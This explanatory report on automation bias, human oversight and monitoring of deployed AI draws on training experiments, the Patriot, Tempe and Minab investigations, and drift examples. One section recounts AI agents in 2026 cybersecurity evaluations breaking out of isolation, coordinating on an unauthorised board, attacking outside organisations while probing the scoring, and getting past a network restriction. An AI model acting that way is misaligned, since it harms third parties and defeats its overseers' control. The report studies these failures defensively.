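People may take the risk of failure more seriously after experiencing one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who supervised a simulated industrial process. A decision aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check its diagnoses against other readings. All of them learned that the aid might fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

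The experiment compared practice directly with a warning, which makes it more useful for designing a course than many larger studies. Participants who had seen failures later checked more of the readings before accepting a diagnosis, though they still did not check everything they needed to. Because the experiment had so few participants, it is better evidence about checking than about the number of wrong decisions.

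Exposure to bad advice may not be enough to teach people to resist it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Trainees probably need an instructor, or at least prompt feedback, to learn which advice was wrong and what could have revealed the error. At the base, an exercise could replay a shot at a rescue drone and show the operator the radio message that would have prevented it.

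Instructors also have to decide how often the system should fail during training. If half of the proposals in an exercise are wrong for no apparent reason, operators may learn to distrust the model and reject correct proposals. Failures that resemble the model's real mistakes, such as misidentifying geese at dawn, would teach them when to look more closely. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with chatbot practice. A school could find out what the practice adds by giving some students only the lecture.

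### General knowledge of AI

An armed force could instead teach everyone the basics of AI in the hope of improving their judgment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

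The researchers also measured each person's background in AI. The figures below show how likely people were to change their answer after advice from an AI:

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak, at a middling level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as reading about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
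| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. If a little knowledge causes more reliance, a short introductory course could make novices easier to mislead.

The experiment cannot establish whether learning about AI affects automation bias, because the researchers measured people's existing knowledge and did not assign anyone to learn about AI. People who know more about AI probably differ in other ways too. The estimates for the most knowledgeable participants are also based on very few people, since only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. The measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so someone who kept every first answer, right or wrong, would appear to have no automation bias.

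Kahn and colleagues later ran the same task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and examined right and wrong advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison covered cases in which the pictures were easier and the AI contradicted a person's first answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these cases and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of the cases and the civilians in 45.1 per cent.

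The cadets also seemed to use information about testing sensibly. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The young civilians responded about equally to both descriptions.

The cadets were better at the task to begin with, though. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to follow advice. In a further analysis, Kahn and colleagues controlled for this difference, along with age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. They estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice from an AI 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

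In that analysis, people's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, so general knowledge of AI, at least as the survey measured it, does not explain the cadets' advantage. Military training may explain it, but so may the way West Point selects its students, the three years between the two surveys, or the fact that the civilians came from nine countries. The experiment supports the idea that some future officers resist bad advice well, but it does not show that a particular course taught them to, because attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned.

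The cadets often rejected correct advice, which deserves as much attention as their low rate of automation bias. They may sometimes have done so because they were confident in their first answer rather than because they distrusted AI. But whatever taught them to resist wrong advice did not make them better at accepting correct advice. An air-defence crew with the same habits might rarely shoot at a rescue drone but still let hostile ones through.

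### Whether the effect lasts

A training course has to work months later, on a night shift, with whatever version of the model is then in use. The experiments provide little evidence on whether it does. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, the online workers about 15 and the physicians in Pakistan 75. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested people soon after training, not after a long period of routine work in which the aid was nearly always right.

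The effect may well fade. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. At the base, a crew that learned caution from failures in an exercise would then spend months using a good model and learn to be less cautious. Short refresher exercises could counteract this, and unassisted practice could also slow the loss of skill over months of use, but how often crews need them would have to be measured.

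Updating the model can also make training outdated. Suppose a course teaches operators that the model mistakes geese for drones at dawn. The next version recognises geese but labels the rescue team's new drone as hostile. Operators who learned a list of errors will check the geese carefully and approve the shot at the drone. Those who learned a procedure, such as looking at the camera picture before the label and calling the guards about anything unfamiliar, are more likely to catch the mistake. This argument for teaching procedures is plausible, but it needs to be tested with crews who train on one version and then use another.

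Suppose untrained operators follow 20 per cent of an AI system's wrong proposals and trained operators follow 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 200 wrong proposals in each group, if all the answers are independent. With ten wrong proposals per operator, that means 20 operators per group.

If answers from the same person have a correlation of only 0.1, however, the researcher needs about 38 operators per group, or 76 in all, and more if some leave before a second test three months later. A single base does not have that many operators, so several bases would have to take part. This may be why researchers more often test students and online workers.

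### From paid volunteers to crews under pressure

Crews probably also sometimes follow wrong advice against better evidence, since radiologists, physicians, cadets and online workers have all done so in tasks that have little in common. The size of the effect is much harder to generalise, because it ranges from a few per cent of cases to more than half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

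Volunteers have little at stake. The online workers in the study by Buçinca and colleagues received $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course grade. An operator who may kill a member of a rescue team has far more reason to check. That operator may also fear letting a hostile drone through, and may hesitate to contradict the machine in front of a superior. Because some of these pressures encourage checking and others discourage it, a laboratory result could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

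Experimenters can reproduce time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in computational pathology, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7 per cent of cases. A time limit did not make it more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a change. But people under time pressure moved their judgments closer to the AI's, so their errors could become more severe when it was wrong. At the base, where an operator approves or rejects each shot, relying more on the label could turn doubtful rejections into approvals.

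Experiments also present errors more often than most crews would encounter them. A quarter of the AI's suggestions about meals were wrong, and half of the suggestions in the trials with AI-trained physicians were wrong. Such experiments, like short trials with many proposals a day, provide little evidence about whether operators stay attentive through a quiet night shift.

The experiments are most useful to a buyer for deciding what to try with real crews. The base could compare its present screen with one that shows the picture before the label and another that adds an independent warning light. It could train half of the crews with simulated failures and half with a lecture of the same length. Testers would record wrong shots, missed drones and the time per check for each combination of screen and training, and repeat the exercise after the next model update without telling the crews which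 mistakes had changed.

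## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators start from a real loss and work back through logs, recordings, orders and interviews, some of which outside researchers rarely see. This lets them establish what the person in charge could see and do, and which earlier decisions had left that person with few options.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

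On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a board of inquiry's findings, the battery's crew saw a symbol on the screen indicating a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

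At the invented base, a minute is enough for four proper checks. The Patriot crew had the time but almost nothing to check the symbol against, for reasons that went back to several earlier decisions:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
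- The battery had deployed before its communications equipment arrived. It reached its headquarters by radio through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew's query relied on an encrypted identification mode, because nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler backup mode. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that its own crew may not have been able to see.
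- Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training covered generic threats more than the recognition of false alarms.
- The rules of engagement let crews fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, so the computer's label in effect also gave permission to shoot.

The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew's training had covered only that possibility.

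On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. An officer at battalion headquarters saw the false missile on her screen and ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In this account, nobody decided to shoot. The precaution depended on everyone who could lift it knowing which mode the system was in.

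In a January 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had succeeded, or probably succeeded, against all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had performed poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem permanently. It also judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq a few missiles came in among some 41,000 allied flights, or more than 4,500 flights per missile. In those conditions, a rule to fire when identification is in doubt puts far more friends than enemies at risk.

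The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, reported in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that tests before the war had revealed misclassified tracks, but that neither the software nor the training had dealt with them adequately. The Army revised its training afterwards, but Hawley doubted that this went far enough because the Army kept moving people to new posts before they became expert. He considered an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice.

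In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that decades of added automation have left operators with a small but nearly impossible role, because they must judge a complex system's output in seconds without being able to inspect the data behind it. The two Patriot cases support this, but they also show that much of the problem was ordinary and fixable, such as codes that nobody had loaded.

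### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

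| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television programme |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detects Herzberg; the car is travelling at about 71 km/h |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software labels her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for one second |
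| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alarm and begins to slow |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier movements, so it never detected that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. They had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking at false alarms and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave her no warning during that second.

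At 71 km/h, the car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 57 metres to stop. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator therefore had the time and means to intervene, unlike the Patriot crew, who lacked information. The car was about 4 metres from Herzberg when the alarm sounded.

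The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also traced the conditions for that failure to Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the operator's phone. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, to avoid interference between the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB attributed the weak risk assessment and poor supervision to an inadequate safety culture, and criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight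 of such tests.

Uber suspended its road tests. Before resuming them, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time, kept Volvo's braking switched on and removed the one-second pause. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She nearly fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, but she could have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber had assigned her to monitor the car alone for hours, although it rarely needed her, and had done little to check whether she was still watching.

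### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two Tomahawks hit the compound and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. KEYT reports that Iranian state media give a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

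The United States has published no findings on the strike on a school in Iran. In March, an unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation. KEYT reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, received the results in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay publication until after the elections, although a Pentagon official said the inquiry was continuing. As of 22 November, officials had still not named the causes, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying an article in The Atlantic.

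The latest findings from an official body come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission drew on interviews with 73 people, satellite images, photographs and video. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission's finding that the failure to update the targeting data and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

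The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, and lawyers dispute the mission's legal conclusion. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects its reasoning, and *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. These objections concern whether the strike was a war crime and do not address how a school came to be on a target list.

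#### An outdated record

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval compound. Satellite images show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

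The accounts differ in some details. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images in which the school did not appear. Images from 2019 should have shown its walls and playground, so the pictures were probably older or too poor in quality, or nobody looked at them closely. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times, reports that the mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. Relying on that intelligence would be a different mistake from using an old database entry, although both could have contributed.

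A person reviewing the target might have had little reason to question it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had to compare current satellite images with older ones to see that the site had changed, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

They may also have had little time. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an image comparison took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about three days for ten analysts on eight-hour shifts. Unlike an air-defence crew, which cannot wait three days, the planners of this campaign chose when it began. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, drew a similar distinction to Bloomberg between rushing to hit planned targets and responding to an attack. The Pentagon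 had also cut the staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm, and none of them reviewed the site, though no rule required them to.

#### Whether AI contributed

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, combined radar signals, images and communications into a single picture for commanders. In Iran it also identified the best unit to strike a target and proposed how to do it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, but The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, but their answer is not public.

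Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because people who had seen warnings about old data would have had little reason to assume that the software was checking it. Both could be true if different people saw different screens, or if the alerts covered the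 age of a record but not contradictions between records.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | UN mission, preliminary American assessment, fragments of a Tomahawk | Well supported, though Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting record was out of date | UN mission and officials who spoke to several outlets | Well supported |
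| Staff relied too much on AI | Unnamed officials familiar with the inquiry | Alleged |
| Staff ignored alerts in the software | Three unnamed sources | Alleged |
| AI decided on the attack by itself | No published evidence | Central Command's chief says that people make the final decisions |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that AI made an independent decision. Outdated records can lead to civilian deaths even when no AI is involved. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after targeting staff failed to notice that their maps and databases did not show its current address.

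AI could still have contributed to the Minab strike by reducing human checking. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. Staff may have spent some of those hours formatting and copying, and others noticing that something looked wrong. If commanders used the saved time to approve more targets, and staff assumed that the software had checked the records, nobody was checking them, which would be a failure of function allocation. Confirming this would require the Pentagon to publish who was responsible for checking the age of each record, what Maven showed them and how long they spent on this target.

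Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly found some anomalies. This addresses the reported weakness, but it also gives staff more reason to leave the checking to the software. The defence bills in both houses would make the Pentagon hand over its report. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

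### AI agents that escaped their tests, 2026

Like the Tempe car when it killed someone, some of the AI models that reached real organisations in 2026 were still in development. These models worked as agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. To measure how dangerous an agent could be if someone misused it, developers ask it to break into a practice target. The test is safe only if the agent cannot reach anything else.

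On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that two named Claude models and an internal one had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that software planted by one of the models had run on 15 systems. In a larger incident from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

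METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published a short report in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The people running the evaluation were formally in charge throughout and could have stopped the attack if they had known what was happening, but they learned that their agents were probably responsible only a week after it had ended. Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest one.

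Three safeguards failed or were missing. The barrier designed to separate the tests' practice environment from the outside world did not hold. The agents could act on outside systems without a person's approval, so authorisation depended on the agents staying within the task. Monitoring did not raise an alarm in time for anyone to intervene.

More human supervisors would not have solved the last problem, because reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person more than 190 hours. Prior control suits this situation better. A developer can block all outside connections by default, have an independent team try to get through the barrier before the test, and stop every agent automatically at the first unexpected connection. A person then has to investigate one alarm instead of reading every message.

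Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier parts of its training for several weeks. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The September incident was much smaller, but it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, which were therefore still incomplete.

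Most of this evidence comes from the developers, who have commercial and legal reasons to present it carefully. METR's report is a partial check on OpenAI's account. Even by the companies' own accounts, an organisation can lose control of a system before anyone has approved it for use. An evaluation with real tools and connections is a form of operation, so it needs its own limits, permissions and monitoring.

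### The cases by lifecycle stage

| Stage | Patriot | Tempe | Minab | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Criteria too broad | One-second pause without a warning | Analysts' notes not connected to the targeting database (reported) | Barrier to the outside did not hold |
| Testing | Known identification failures left unsolved | Public road tests without a formal safety plan | Unknown | The test itself caused the harm |
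| People and procedures | Training to trust the system | One operator instead of two | Reliance on software to catch old data (alleged) | No approval needed for outside actions |
| Moment of use | About a minute, little information | Enough time, no attention | Minutes for work that had taken hours (reported) | Nobody stopped the attacks in time |
| Change afterwards | More training; board urged more operator control | Second operator, attention monitoring | New software checks | Pauses and stronger controls |

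A requirement for a stop button would have changed little in any of these four cases, because the people in charge already had a way to stop the system. The Patriot crew could have held fire, the Uber operator could have braked, Central Command could have removed the school from its list, and the AI developers could have shut down their tests. They lacked a reason to act because information was missing, late or unread.

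### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know the outcome of the events they review. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. The analysts' 2019 note was one of a great many observations about sites in Iran, most of which never mattered, but it now looks like an obvious warning. To judge whether a reasonable organisation would have acted on it, an investigator would need to know how many similar notes existed and how many were wrong.

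Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace the causes. The NTSB traced the Tempe crash to the operator, Uber and the state of Arizona, while the criminal case went no further than the operator. An inquiry's independence affects this choice. The NTSB had no stake in Uber's programme and published its evidence. The Pentagon is investigating itself and decides when to release the findings.

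The greatest weakness of accident investigations is that they examine only failures. Nobody counted how often a Patriot crew saw the system mislabel an aircraft and correctly held fire. Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft during some 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 60,000 independent flights without a wrong shot to rule out a rate that high. The one-in-20,000 rate is a poor measure of crews' control, because some aircraft passed several batteries and others none.

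An investigator who sees only the files on wrong shots can mistake a common habit for a cause. Suppose a crew stops 34 of the 38 wrong shots an AI system proposes in a month. Investigators examine the four that went ahead and find that the operator skipped the camera picture each time. If the operator skipped it only those four times, skipping it led to a wrong shot every time. If the operator skipped it for all 38 proposals, the habit does not explain why four shots went ahead and 34 did not. The files on the four shots would look the same in both cases, so investigators can tell them apart only if the crew's records also show what operators did when they stopped a wrong shot.

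## Observation of systems in service: monitoring, drift and updates

Post-integration monitoring means watching a system, its users and its connections for unwanted behaviour after the system enters service. At the invented base, this covers the classifier, the people who check it and the systems linked to it, because each can change without the others. A crew's records show how it dealt with wrong proposals only if someone also collects them on nights without incidents.

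### What to watch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six kinds, covering a system's functions, infrastructure, users, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. A larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers concerned users, so research may have neglected them. The workshops collected opinions, which indicate where practitioners struggle but not how often monitoring fails.

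The base might watch the following:

| What to watch | An indicator at the base | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of camera pictures too dark or blurred to use | The model has less information than it had in the tests |
| Outputs | Alarms per 1,000 objects and seconds per classification | The traffic has changed, or the model's error rate has |
| Overrides | Proposals rejected and time spent on each check | The crew distrusts a good model or has stopped checking |
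| Operators' skill | Drones that operators recognise without the model's label | They can no longer catch its mistakes or work without it |
| Connections | Versions of linked software, and launches that follow another system's message | Another system has changed what this one receives or does |

A system can monitor some of its own inputs, but this monitoring can also fail. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as the software failing to detect that its view had degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. The inquiry covers about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a step required before a recall, according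 to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026).

### The same alarm in a different month

Suppose the base receives a new classifier that detects 95 per cent of hostile drones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless objects. During an enemy offensive, half of the 1,000 objects that approach in a month are hostile. The classifier flags 475 of the 500 hostile drones and 10 of the 500 harmless objects, so 98 per cent of its alarms are correct.

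After a ceasefire, only 1 per cent of the objects are hostile. The classifier now flags nine or ten of the 10 hostile drones and about 20 of the 990 harmless objects, and only 32 per cent of its alarms are right. If p is the share of objects that are hostile, then:

share of alarms that are right = 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

The model has not changed, and a tester would measure the same two error rates as before. But the operators learned during the offensive that about 49 alarms in 50 were right, which gave them good reason to approve quickly. If they keep approving every alarm, the base will shoot at about 20 harmless objects a month, twice as many as during the offensive. The opposite mistake could be worse. If a crew learned in peacetime to reject two alarms in three and kept doing so in the next offensive, it would let through more than 300 of the 475 drones that the classifier flags.

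A partial remedy is to show operators how many of last month's alarms were right and to warn them when the threat changes. The override record then helps show whether they have adapted. After the ceasefire, a crew that checks properly should reject about 20 of its 29 proposals a month. If it rejects only two, it probably has only nominal control over the rest.

### A change in frequency or in appearance

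The ceasefire changed how common hostile drones are. If the enemy starts flying a drone with a new shape, or snow changes the background of every picture, the classifier's error rates may change too. Both kinds of change are forms of distribution shift. A commander can respond to a change in frequency alone by briefing the operators and adjusting the orders, but when the appearance changes, engineers usually need new images to retrain the model.

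The crew cannot tell from the number of alarms alone which kind of change has occurred. Suppose they get 48 alarms in a month instead of the expected 29. The classifier would produce about that many at its usual error rates if 3 per cent of the objects were hostile instead of 1 per cent. It would also produce about that many if the hostile share stayed at 1 per cent but it now wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of harmless objects. The base may be facing a new attack in the first case and a failing classifier in the second. To find out which, someone has to establish what the flagged objects were. About 60 per cent of the alarms would be right in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

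A fall in the detection rate is even harder to notice. If a new type of drone cuts the rate from 95 to 50 per cent, the classifier flags five of the 10 hostile drones. Alarms drop from about 29 a month to 25, a change that could easily happen by chance.

### One turn of the monitoring loop

The base can look for missed drones by flying its own. A monitoring loop built on such flights might run like this:

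1. Baseline: before the classifier enters service, testers establish that it detects 95 per cent of hostile drones, or about 19 in every 20 test flights.
2. Indicator: each month, a separate team flies 20 drones that copy the enemy's current models, with the interceptor disarmed, and counts how many the classifier misses.
3. Threshold: five or more misses require action. A classifier that still detected 95 per cent would miss that many in fewer than one month in 300, while one that detected only half would do so almost every month.
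4. Authority: the team reports to the base's air-defence officer, whom the orders name and who can restrict the system without asking headquarters.
5. Restriction: in October the classifier misses nine flights. The officer forbids firing without approval at night and posts extra guards to look for drones. If the misses continued, the officer could withdraw the classifier and have operators work from the radar and cameras alone.
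6. Correction: engineers find that all nine misses involved a new drone with foam wings. They collect images of it and retrain the model.
7. Retest: testers try the new version with a crew and check that it has not become worse at recognising geese or rescue drones. The officer then lifts the restriction.
8. Retraining of users: operators practise with the new version, and its test results become the next baseline.

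The threshold is a compromise. If detection fell only from 95 to 80 per cent, 20 flights a month would reveal the drop in just 37 per cent of months. Acting on four misses would reveal smaller declines sooner, but would also restrict a sound classifier more often.

Participants in the NIST workshops had trouble with several of these steps. Rao and colleagues report that one asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and another was unclear about the plan once someone detected an anomaly.

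Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for American defence projects, includes procedures for deactivating a system or rolling it back to an earlier version. It also tells teams to monitor the loss of human skill and to define conditions for retiring a system automatically. Rolling back works when an update caused the fault, but it would not help against the foam-winged drone, because the earlier version was not trained on images of it either.

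### A hospital model outside its development setting

Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. In Michigan it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At the alarm setting tested, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of those alarms were right.

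The ranking figure does not depend on how common sepsis is, so a lower rate of sepsis alone cannot explain the gap. The patients and records may have differed from those Epic used. The researchers also used their own definition of sepsis onset, which could account for part of the gap. The results come from one hospital system, and the model may do better or worse elsewhere.

The same hospital had already switched the model off in April 2020. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that covid-19 had changed the patient population and that the model was producing false alarms. The hospital had a committee responsible for clinical AI that could withdraw the model quickly.

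### Learning in service and planned changes

The classifier in these examples stays fixed until engineers install a new version. A continually learning model keeps adjusting itself to new data while in use, so it might adapt to the foam-winged drone within days, without needing a retrained version. But the researcher Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that a weapon's certification means less as the weapon keeps learning.

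Someone or something must also label the new examples that a learning model trains on. Suppose the base's classifier learns from every approved proposal as if it were a confirmed hostile drone. After the ceasefire, an operator who approves everything would supply about 29 examples a month, 20 of them mislabelled. The model would become more likely to flag similar harmless objects, and the operator would approve those too. A fixed model avoids this only if engineers check the labels before using them for the next update.

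Monitoring can miss slow change if it compares each version only with the one before. If the share of harmless objects wrongly flagged rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it goes from 2 to 7.2 per cent in a year without any alarming jump. The base should keep a frozen copy of the approved version and compare the current version with it.

Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device together with the device itself, as assessors can under the EU AI Act. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. After approval, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

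The plan must also specify whether a change happens automatically and whether every device gets the same one. If the classifiers at ten bases each learned from local traffic, each would fit its surroundings better, but test flights at one base would no longer reveal much about the classifiers at the other nine.

A plan for the base could allow new images of known drone types and add a release procedure to the limits suggested earlier. The supplier might have to deliver each version to one base first, tell operators what has changed and keep the old version ready for a rollback. Such a plan covers only anticipated changes, so an urgent response to a new weapon may still need a fresh review.

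### Tesla Autopilot before and after its recall

Updating the software does not guarantee that people will supervise it better. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles, according to Teslarati, and expanded the investigation in June 2022.

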